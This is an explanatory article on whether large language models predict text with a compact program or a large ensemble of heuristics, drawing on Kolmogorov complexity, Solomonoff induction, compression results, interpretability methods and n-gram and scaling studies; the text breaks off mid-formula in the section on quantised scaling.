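# Do large language models learn a short program or a vast collection of heuristics?

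## What does it mean to predict text with a short program or with many heuristics?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its developers choose a design, feed it a very large body of text, and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Because the developers don't write the rules the network uses to predict, researchers have to find out what the trained network computes, much as biologists have to find out how a cell works.

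There are two main ideas about what a language model learns from predicting text. One is that training pushes the model towards a short program that captures how the text came about, since a short program that predicts well is the best explanation of the data. The other is that the model learns an enormous number of heuristics, each right often enough to be useful, and predicts well by adding up their contributions. The difference matters most for inputs unlike anything in the training text, where a correct program keeps working but a heuristic may not. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

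### Next-token prediction and its loss

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A smaller model in the same family has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The training task, next-token prediction, is to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. To produce a reply, the software picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

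The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. With base-2 logarithms, this is the number of bits of surprise per token. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one with probability 1 adds none. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that an ideal code needs the same number of bits to store the token, provided the decoder has the same model, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it better.

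Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from that equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, the loss fell from about 1.4 per token to 1.1. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that such numbers depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, and that they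 leave out all training after the first stage. A lower loss also doesn't show whether a model has learned a short program or many heuristics, since a better general procedure or another million rules of thumb would lower it.

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numbers that start at random values. After each batch of text, gradient descent calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the step size. Each step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights. The basic formula doesn't measure the length of a program or compare one finished procedure with another.

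Suppose the training text contains "86 + 72 = 158" and every answer is a single token. The sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 can take 1,999 values. A network that spread its probability evenly over them would give 158 a probability of 1/1,999 and have a loss of about 11 bits. Any change of weights that makes 158 more likely lowers the loss on this line, whether it adds a stored fact, a rough rule or a piece of real arithmetic.

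### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. The running list at each position in the text is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because later layers can use what earlier layers added.

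Attention moves information only from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". One kind of attention unit finds the first "Aunt" and copies forward the word that followed it, which makes "Sally" a likely continuation. In "86 + 72 =", attention can bring both numbers to the equals sign, where the model has to predict the answer.

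The other half of each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights and adds up the results. When the input contains a certain pattern, the total is high and the neuron becomes active. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a token with logit z is e^z divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

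This design allows for both heuristics and a short program. Many weak signals can combine into a confident prediction because their contributions add up. The network can also carry out a procedure of several steps, since later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

### Three ways to add

Three different devices could add two whole numbers from 0 to 999. One is a table that stores the answer for every pair. It has 1,000 × 1,000 entries, and each takes about 11 bits because there are 1,999 possible sums, so the table needs about 11 million bits.

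Column addition needs far less. It adds the units, writes down the last digit, carries 1 if the total reached ten, and repeats with the tens and the hundreds. A programmer can write this in perhaps 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. Here, an algorithm means a procedure that can be stated briefly and gives the right answer on every input of its kind, including inputs never seen. Column addition is an algorithm in this sense, and the same few lines can add thirty-digit numbers.

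A third device consists of heuristics, simple rules that respond to a local pattern in the input and are often, but not always, right. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes one such neuron in a Llama model. It activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Four invented rules like this one show how such a device could handle 86 + 72. The range rules need only the rough sizes of the two numbers.

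| Rule that applies to 86 + 72 | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are even, so the answer is even | + | + | + | + |
| The last digits are 6 and 2, so the answer ends in 8 | + | | + | + |
| The answer lies between 150 and 180 | | + | + | + |
| The answer lies between 140 and 165 | + | + | + | |
| Votes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158 gets four votes. Ten other answers get three, and the rest get fewer. If each vote adds 5 points to a logit, softmax gives 158 a probability of about 93 per cent, a loss of a tenth of a bit, although no single rule computes the sum. A large set of such rules is a heuristic ensemble, which many papers call a "bag of heuristics". Stating one range rule takes about 70 bits: an upper and a lower limit for each of the two numbers and for the answer, plus a strength. Three thousand rules, to take a round figure, need 210,000 bits, which is a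 fiftieth of the size of the table and about 130 times the size of the program.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the comparison exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Let x be the list of all million sums. The table is essentially the list itself, but a program that does column addition in a loop prints the same list and takes less than 2,000 bits, so K(x) is less than 2,000 bits. For a list of a million random numbers in the same range, K would almost certainly be close to 11 million bits, because the list has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No general method can compute K, so a known program gives only an upper limit. The shortest-program predictor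 is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity among those that predict the data equally well. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff built a theory of ideal prediction on the same preference for short programs.

Text is never perfectly predictable, so a fair comparison also has to count prediction errors. Description length does this by adding the bits needed to specify a model to the bits needed to encode the data using that model. Greene calculated both for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 600 million weights. It compressed a megabyte of news from 2026 to 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for the common compression program gzip. With the weights included, at one byte each, the total was 4,801 bits per byte. Greene extrapolates that the model would have to compress about 2.88 gigabytes of such text before its total beat that of zstd, another standard compressor. But the size of the weight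 file is also only an upper limit on K, because a network could use millions of weights to compute a function that a page of code would express, and counting the weights wouldn't reveal this.

### Agreement in training, disagreement elsewhere

If 300,000 of the million sums appear in the training text, the table can store them, column addition gets them right, and a well-tuned set of rules can reproduce them. All three then have almost no loss on the training examples, so we can't use those examples to tell them apart.

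The devices differ on the other 700,000 sums. The table has no entry for them, column addition gets every one right, and the rules succeed wherever enough of them overlap. But if too few training examples fell in the right region to produce the rule for 140 to 165, then 158, 168 and 178 tie at three votes each, and the device may be wrong by exactly 10 or 20. On 1,204 + 377, which lies outside the range, its last-digit rules could still favour answers ending in 1 while no range rule picks out 1,581. Such mistakes are far better evidence about the mechanism than a high score on familiar sums.

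Heuristics can fail more badly than that. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes an image classifier for skin lesions that tended to label photographs with a ruler in them as malignant, because the malignant lesions in its training set more often had a ruler beside them. Still, *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) notes that programmers rely on heuristics where they believe that no efficient method solves every case. Most of what people write probably can't be predicted by a perfect short method like the one for addition, and for much of it a good set of heuristics may be the best that any predictor of practical size can do.

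### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers can also look inside the network by training a probe. This is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the answer to a sum is even, from the model's internal activity. If the probe works on new prompts, that activity contains the information, but Sawant and Krejčí stress that the model may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by switching that part off and seeing what breaks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes setting the part's activity to zero, its average or a random value, or replacing it with the part's activity on another input. The three adding devices would break in different ways. Erasing one entry of the table would lose one sum. Removing the rule for 140 to 165 would make a cluster of nearby sums uncertain. Disabling the carry in column addition would give 58 for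 86 + 72 and cause a similar error in every other sum that needs a carry.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting some of the activity in one run of a network with activity saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and the other asking the same about the Colosseum. They copy the activity at one layer and one position from the first run into the second. The answer changes from Rome to Paris, so that activity was enough to produce the difference, at least for this pair of prompts. Patching would also give a precise test of whether a network adds using an internal signal for "carry 1 to the hundreds". If it does, copying that signal from 86 + 72 into 21 + 17 should change the answer from 38 to 138, and copying it into other sums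 should also add 100.

### The two hypotheses

According to the short-program hypothesis, a trained model predicts text mainly with compact procedures that it reuses across many inputs, and the full program it has learned is not much longer than the shortest one that would predict as well. Even that shortest program would be long, because any good predictor of text has to contain many names, dates and other facts. According to the heuristic-ensemble hypothesis, the model predicts text with a very large number of rules that each apply to a narrow range of inputs, and no compact procedure produces their combined output.

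Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, leans towards the short program. Mitchell quotes him as saying that a network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues lean towards many heuristics, and Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* applies this view to today's generative AI in general. Some critics go further. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, attributes much of the models' success to approximate retrieval of memorised text, which is closer to a lookup table.

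Reliable answers far outside the training range would be evidence for a short program, especially if patching one internal step changed the answers exactly as that program predicts. Errors concentrated where training examples were sparse would be evidence for heuristics, as would ablations that each hurt performance on only a small family of inputs.

Many possibilities lie between a short program and a collection of heuristics. A model might run an algorithm for one task and heuristics for another, or use an algorithm for part of a task and rules for the rest. Rules can also build up into an algorithm. For example, a hundred rules for the last digit of a sum, one for each pair of digits, make up the units column of column addition. According to Downes (2026), *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, argues that models can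 grasp unifying principles, but do so through a variety of mechanisms running in parallel, without the human preference for a single principle. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), the Yale linguist Tom McCoy compares the models' grasp of symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, which looks like scattered dots up close and forms a pattern from further away.

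With so many candidates, it helps to write each one down before examining the model's internals. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparing quantities. It derives the correct rule and several heuristics from the task itself, then measures how well each predicts the model's answers and how well each matches the effects of interventions on the model's internal activity.

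## What would the shortest program that predicts text be like?

In 1964, Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that uses every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can run it, but it gives the short-program hypothesis an exact standard. Mathematicians can prove how fast it would learn, and researchers can check whether a trained language model behaves like it.

### A weighted mixture of programs

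Solomonoff induction gives every program a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains these weights with a computer that reads its program from a stream of coin flips. The chance that the flips begin with a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024. Solomonoff induction then discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. It predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

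Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. The first repeats "01" forever and takes 10 bits. The second prints 01010101 followed by only ones and takes 15 bits. The first program has 32 times the weight of the second, so the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97 per cent. If a 0 comes next, the second program no longer fits the data.

The next token in a text is rarely certain, so it's easier to use an equivalent version in which each program assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each token, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that token. When "The Earth revolves around the" continues with "sun", programs that assigned "sun" a high probability gain weight relative to the others.

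### How fast the mixture learns

Assume that the text comes from a source μ, a program that gives the correct probabilities, and that K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole text x, written M(x), is a sum over all programs. The true source contributes one term to that sum, so the sum is at least as large as that term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

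Taking negative logarithms to base 2 gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each negative logarithm here is a total loss in bits. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true source from the start. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that this bound holds for every sequence, not just on average.

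The limit doesn't grow with the length of the text. If the source takes a million bits to state and the text has 10^13 tokens, the excess is at most 10^−7 bits per token on average. There could therefore be at most a million tokens that the source was sure of but to which the mixture gave a probability of 1/2. Even a source of 100 billion bits would leave an excess of no more than 0.01 bits per token. The mixture's remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no predictor can remove.

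In principle, then, today's training sets hold more than enough text to learn a very complicated source. The difficulty is in the computing.

### Why nobody can run it

To calculate M(x) exactly, a computer would have to find every program that produces x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others run forever, and no general method can distinguish the two. Chedid notes that a computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one that produces x. But there is no way to calculate how much weight is still missing.

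Sterkenburg gives an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can match the ideal, Solomonoff's mixture. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build an infinite sequence of binary digits by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit. Yet a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and picking the less likely digit, so Solomonoff's mixture would eventually predict it almost perfectly. For a large language model, that program would have to contain the model, so the sequences that defeat the model in this way needn't be simple.

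Limiting program length and running time makes the mixture computable but hardly more practical. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of 100 bits. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. Each further bit doubles the work, and the source in the example above had a million bits. But the very shortest program isn't necessary. Silva (2026) observes in *The program is still there* that a short program which keeps predicting correctly beyond the data it was fitted to has captured something real, whether or not a shorter one exists. Later sections discuss how gradient descent could find or miss such programs.

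A predictor whose average loss is almost ideal can still fail completely on rare tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total loss is within η bits of the mixture's. Its extra squared error is at most about 0.7 × η when averaged over all sources by weight, but can grow to about η × 2^K(μ) on a single source, which is enormous if the source is complex. Their proof replaces the predictions with coin flips after an opening to which the mixture assigns a very low probability. If that probability is 2^−20 and η is 0.01 bits, the predictor can guess at random for about 10,000 digits of a perfectly predictable sequence.

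### Shortest in which language?

The invariance theorem is the exact form of the earlier point that a change of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

If the translator between the languages takes 10 million bits, the choice of language hardly matters for 10^13 tokens of text, but it matters a great deal for column addition, which took about 1,600 bits in the previous section.

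The theorem holds only for languages chosen in advance. Sterkenburg stresses that, for a particular sequence, the choice of language can make the difference as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which a one-letter command prints all of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia would then have almost no complexity. For the same reason, any computable predictor counts as an "approximation" of Solomonoff induction in some language. Li and Teng find that for approximate predictors, changing the language can multiply the error by as much as 4^c, or about a million when c is 10 bits.

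Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the mixture works. The proof above requires only that the true source have some weight w, which limits the excess loss to −log₂ w. Any other way of assigning weights to the same programs would give a similar guarantee. The preference for short programs helps only if the sources we meet are short in the chosen programming language. That seems likely for human text, at least in programming languages that people find natural, but it is an assumption about the world that can't be proved mathematically.

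### Rules and facts in human text

The shortest program that predicts human text would probably consist mostly of facts. Grammar, arithmetic and the usual structure of a letter or a legal argument are general rules, some of them very short. But no rule yields accidents of history such as the name of a village, the date of a battle or the past tense of "go".

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes a formal way to separate structure from accident. To specify a string x, first describe a set S that contains it, then give the position of x in that set:

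K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂ |S|

Here |S| is the number of strings in the set. The best explanation of x is the simplest set for which the two sides are equal. The description of that set contains the structure in x, and x's position in the set contains the rest, which is random.

The same accounting shows which facts belong in the program. Suppose a person's birth year is equally likely to be any of 200 years, so stating it takes 7.6 bits. If the year appears once in the text, storing it saves 7.6 bits of loss but adds 7.6 bits to the program, so there is no net saving. If it appears a thousand times, storing it saves more than 7,600 bits. The shortest program would therefore store the facts that recur and treat the rest as unpredictable.

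A billion such facts at 20 bits each would take 2.5 gigabytes, many times more than most collections of rules. Spread over 10^13 tokens, they would add only 0.002 bits per token. A large model can therefore be close to the shortest program that predicts equally well, and its size alone is not evidence that it is a collection of heuristics. That depends on whether the model applies the same compact procedures to all those facts or has separate rules for each family of facts.

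The shortest program could also be extremely slow, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. It might simulate large parts of human history to predict the next word of a newspaper. Fortnow illustrates the gap between the shortest program and the best fast one with a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A 256-bit key and a page of code could produce a million digits, so the string has a very short description. Yet Fortnow proves that any efficient predictor that does at least as well as coin-flipping on such strings must give almost equal probabilities to all of them. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so the best program it can run may be nothing like the shortest one.

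### Prediction as compression

The description length defined earlier corresponds to the length of a message sent with a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the model and then the data, encoded with the model's probabilities. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that makes the whole message shortest. A more complicated model is worth having only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

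Arithmetic coding turns probabilities into bits. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has a width of 1/64. A binary fraction that identifies this interval needs about log₂ 64 = 6 bits, plus at most two more for the whole message. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the tokens. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the method suits neural networks because the probabilities can change with every symbol.

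*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) combined large models with arithmetic coding. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., 2025) summarises this line of work as showing that language models compress better than classical programs when the size of the weights, which the decoder also needs, is not counted. According to *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025), Delétang and colleagues did count the weights, and this reduced the models' advantage.

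Prequential coding removes the need to send the weights. The sender and the receiver install the same training program with the same random starting values. The sender encodes the first piece of text with the untrained network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that piece, so they have identical and slightly better networks for the next one. At the end the receiver has the whole text and the trained network. The length of the message is the sum of the losses, each measured before the network trained on that piece, plus the length of the training program.

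A raw parameter count overstates a model's complexity. A network with 70 billion random 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, but a few lines of code and a random seed can regenerate it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Training adds only the information the network absorbs from the data, which can be estimated from the losses during training. Suppose a network with a trillion 16-bit weights is trained on 10^13 tokens in a single pass, with an average loss of 2.0 bits per token, and the finished network would have a loss of 1.9 bits per token on the same text. The difference adds up to 10^12 bits, a sixteenth of the size of the weight file. Even this may be too high, because a network that learns slowly incurs extra loss from the same regularity many times before it has learned it.

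### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Elmoznino and colleagues treat it as prequential coding on a small scale. The fixed weights act as the training program, and the network's activations represent the model it has fitted to the examples so far. The sum of the next-token losses over the prompt then equals the prequential code length of the examples. Training on many kinds of text lowers this sum, so it favors networks that find a good explanation from few examples, and simple explanations can be found from the fewest.

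The researchers tested this by training small transformers of the same design to predict either the next example or, as a control, examples that had already appeared in the prompt. With few examples, the next-example networks did better on new cases in all three families of tasks: straight-line relationships, sums of waves, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Given 15 noisy points from a cubic curve, the control networks fitted needlessly wiggly curves, while the next-example networks stayed close to the true one. With many examples, the difference disappeared.

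This is good evidence that next-token prediction favours simple explanations of the examples in a prompt. It is weaker evidence that the network itself is a short program, because the full code length also includes the length of the learner, which next-token loss doesn't measure. A network could contain a separate, clumsy learning rule for each family of tasks and still have a low loss on all of them. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did worse at Mastermind than a much smaller network trained on the game, and even worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted from how often each answer had come up. Whatever GPT-4 used to learn from examples was not general enough to cover this simple game.

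### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weights and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. They build a program for any text x from four parts: the model's weights, the arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for whatever the model writes after x. Each seed gives a valid program, so all these programs belong to Solomonoff's sum, M(x), and their combined weight, M̄(x), can't be larger than M(x). A lower loss makes the arithmetic code shorter, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

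The proof treats the weights as part of the programming language, so they don't count toward the program's length. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, this puts about 10^12 bits into the additive constant of the invariance theorem. The rest of the argument needs only a predictor that supplies probabilities to an arithmetic coder. A lookup table or a collection of three thousand heuristics would also work, as long as it never gave the actual text a probability of zero. The result therefore can't help us decide which kind of predictor a language model is.

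A lower limit can also rise without coming close to the true value. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that M̄(x) can increase while other programs still hold nearly all of the weight in M(x). Prediction depends on the ratio between the weights of a longer and a shorter text, and lower limits on the two weights do little to constrain that ratio. Wan and Mei have to assume that M̄(x) is already close to M(x), and according to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper states this assumption explicitly.

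Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a known class of 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a rule that only counts how often each digit has appeared. By the same argument as the bound above, a mixture that gave this rule a weight of 0.10 could never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. The three best models' results would fit a mixture that gave the counting rule a much smaller weight.

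Zenil and colleagues promote a rival method that searches through small programs, and the models they tested were far smaller than the leading ones. Their results still count against the literal claim that language models in general behave like Solomonoff's mixture. They don't show that such models lack compact procedures for particular tasks, and Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn algorithms. In another of their experiments, candidate programs had to continue a sequence after its first 16 digits, and having the right candidates mattered more than preferring short ones. Giving equal weight to all the programs that fitted got 75 per cent of the digits right, against 65 per cent when shorter programs counted for more.

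### The KoLMogorov Test

In the KoLMogorov Test, Yoran and colleagues gave language models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest Python program that prints each one. The sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia, human DNA and a generator of random short programs. Most sequences were about 128 bytes or shorter. The researchers also trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on up to a million pairs of programs and outputs from the generator.

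| Model | Correct on text | Correct on DNA | Correct on generated sequences | Size of correct programs for generated sequences (gzip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5% | 24.8% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 50.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

The general models' correct programs were longer than gzip's output on every kind of data. In a hand-checked sample, more than 95 per cent of the correct programs for natural data just repeated the input in some form. SeqCoder-8B found real structure in the generated sequences but failed almost completely on natural data. Its programs for the generated sequences were little more than half the size of gzip's output, partly because they were stored in a compact code designed for SeqCoder's own programming language.

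The scores on natural data are hard to interpret because there may be no short program that produces a given 128 bytes of Wikipedia. A good predictor of such a passage relies on facts about language and the world, and a standalone program would need to include them. The generated sequences are a fairer test because each came from a program built from a few simple operations. GPT-4o still failed on 55 per cent of them. Both general models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. Writing a program is also a different skill from predicting text. A network could use a compact procedure to predict a sequence and still be unable to write that procedure in Python, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

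## How could a mass of heuristics produce human-like text?

Solomonoff's mixture is an ideal that no machine can run. The heuristic-ensemble hypothesis, by contrast, starts from the neurons in every transformer, which respond to patterns and add their output to a shared total. The hypothesis has to explain how rules that are crude and often wrong can together produce fluent, sensible text.

### How small votes add up

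Neurons sit in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compare each neuron to an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key, which matches some pattern in the text so far. Its output weights are a value, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern appears. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula for a whole layer. Apart from a constant, it is

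output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where a₁ is the activity of the first neuron, v₁ is its value, and so on. The model turns the stream into logits at the end, so each value acts roughly as a list of votes for some tokens and against others. Geva and colleagues found that keys in the lower layers tend to match shallow patterns, while those in the upper layers respond more to meaning. In the upper layers especially, the values favoured tokens that were likely to come right after the pattern.

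Suppose a children's story continues "The kitten was stuck in the tree, so Dad fetched a", and five rules apply:

- After "a", raise singular nouns.
- After "fetched", raise things that a person can carry.
- After "Dad", raise household objects.
- When someone is stuck, raise things that help in a rescue.
- When the text mentions a tree, raise things for reaching high places.

Each rule adds 1 to the logit of "ladder", so the five rules together multiply its odds against any token without votes by e^5, or about 148. If "ladder" started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and no other token gained votes, it would rise to about 13 per cent. Ten such rules would raise it to 96 per cent. But "rope" fits four of the five rules, so the odds of "ladder" against "rope" grow only by a factor of e, about 2.7. Many rules favour the same general kind of word, which makes fluency fairly easy to achieve,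 but the choice of the exact word can depend on one or two votes.

Adding votes also makes sense in probability theory. If two clues are independent given the answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each clue, which is the same as adding logarithms. Clues in real text overlap, so simple addition would count some evidence twice. But gradient descent adjusts all the rules together, so it can weaken votes that repeat each other.

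### Rules that build on other rules

Fixed votes for single words can't handle some combinations of words. The word "not" makes "good" negative but "bad" positive, so no constant vote for "not" is right in both cases. A neuron that responds only when "not" and "good" appear together solves the problem.

Later layers can do the same with conditions that earlier layers have detected. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a layer that responds to "Michael Jordan" by writing "professional basketball player" into the residual stream. A later rule could then raise the logit of "season" for any athlete who has just been injured. With 10,000 athletes and 100 kinds of event, a separate rule for every pair would require a million rules. Two layers need only 10,100, one for each athlete and one for each kind of event. These rules also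 cover pairs that never occurred in training, provided the network has learned both rules involved.

### How far does counting words go?

The simplest heuristics for text are n-gram rules. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token by counting what followed the last n − 1 tokens in the training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how closely such rules can match a transformer's predictions. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those three words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

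Nguyen trained one model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and a larger model on Wikipedia. For each token of unseen text, Nguyen picked from several hundred rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table shows how often the model's most likely token matched the one predicted by that rule, the one predicted by a single fixed rule, and the actual next token.

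| Compared with the model's top token | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching rule, picked separately for each prediction | 79% | 68% |
| One fixed rule: the longest context of up to seven tokens found in the training text | 57% | 44% |
| Actual next token | 70% | 55% |

The first row makes the rules look better than they are, because Nguyen chose each one after seeing the model's prediction. A choice among several hundred rules can carry more than 8 bits of information, while the TinyStories model's loss was about 1.6 bits per token. A network that worked this way would still need a mechanism for choosing the right rule, and that mechanism could account for much of its skill. Nguyen calls the result a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation. The fixed rule doesn't benefit from this selection, but it still agrees with the model about half the time.

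During training, the model's predictions first moved towards rules with short contexts, then away from these and towards rules with longer ones, as we would expect from a network that learns crude heuristics before better ones. But Nguyen thinks leading models clearly go well beyond n-grams, for instance when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Such models might instead apply similar rules to categories of words, though nobody has yet managed to list them.

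Transformers aren't especially good at storing counts, either. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but finds that methods based on simple counting are better at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities. Transformers' advantage on real text therefore probably comes from regularities that many contexts share.

### Induction heads

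Some rules are far more general than any word count. An induction head, the kind of attention unit that completed a second "Aunt" with "Sally", copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The simplest version takes two layers. An attention unit in the first layer marks every token with the token before it, so "Sally" is marked "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a unit in the second layer attends to the token with that mark and raises the logit of "Sally".

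With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table of all possible pairs would have 10 billion entries. The induction rule predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. This one sentence works for every pair, including those in a name the writer has just made up. The rule is still a heuristic, because text often doesn't repeat itself. For example, the word after "the" usually changes from one occurrence to the next. An ensemble of heuristics could therefore contain some very short rules that apply almost everywhere, alongside a huge number of narrow ones.

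Even this rule may not generalise fully inside a real network. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on longer ones. A network that numbered positions from the start of the text became less accurate as the sequences grew, while one that represented the distance between tokens stayed accurate.

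### A smooth curve from many separate skills

As models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how this could happen if models learn one small skill after another. Their quantisation hypothesis has three assumptions. A model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first. And the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the k-th most useful skill helps with a fraction of tokens

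p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. Suppose each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. After n skills, the average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

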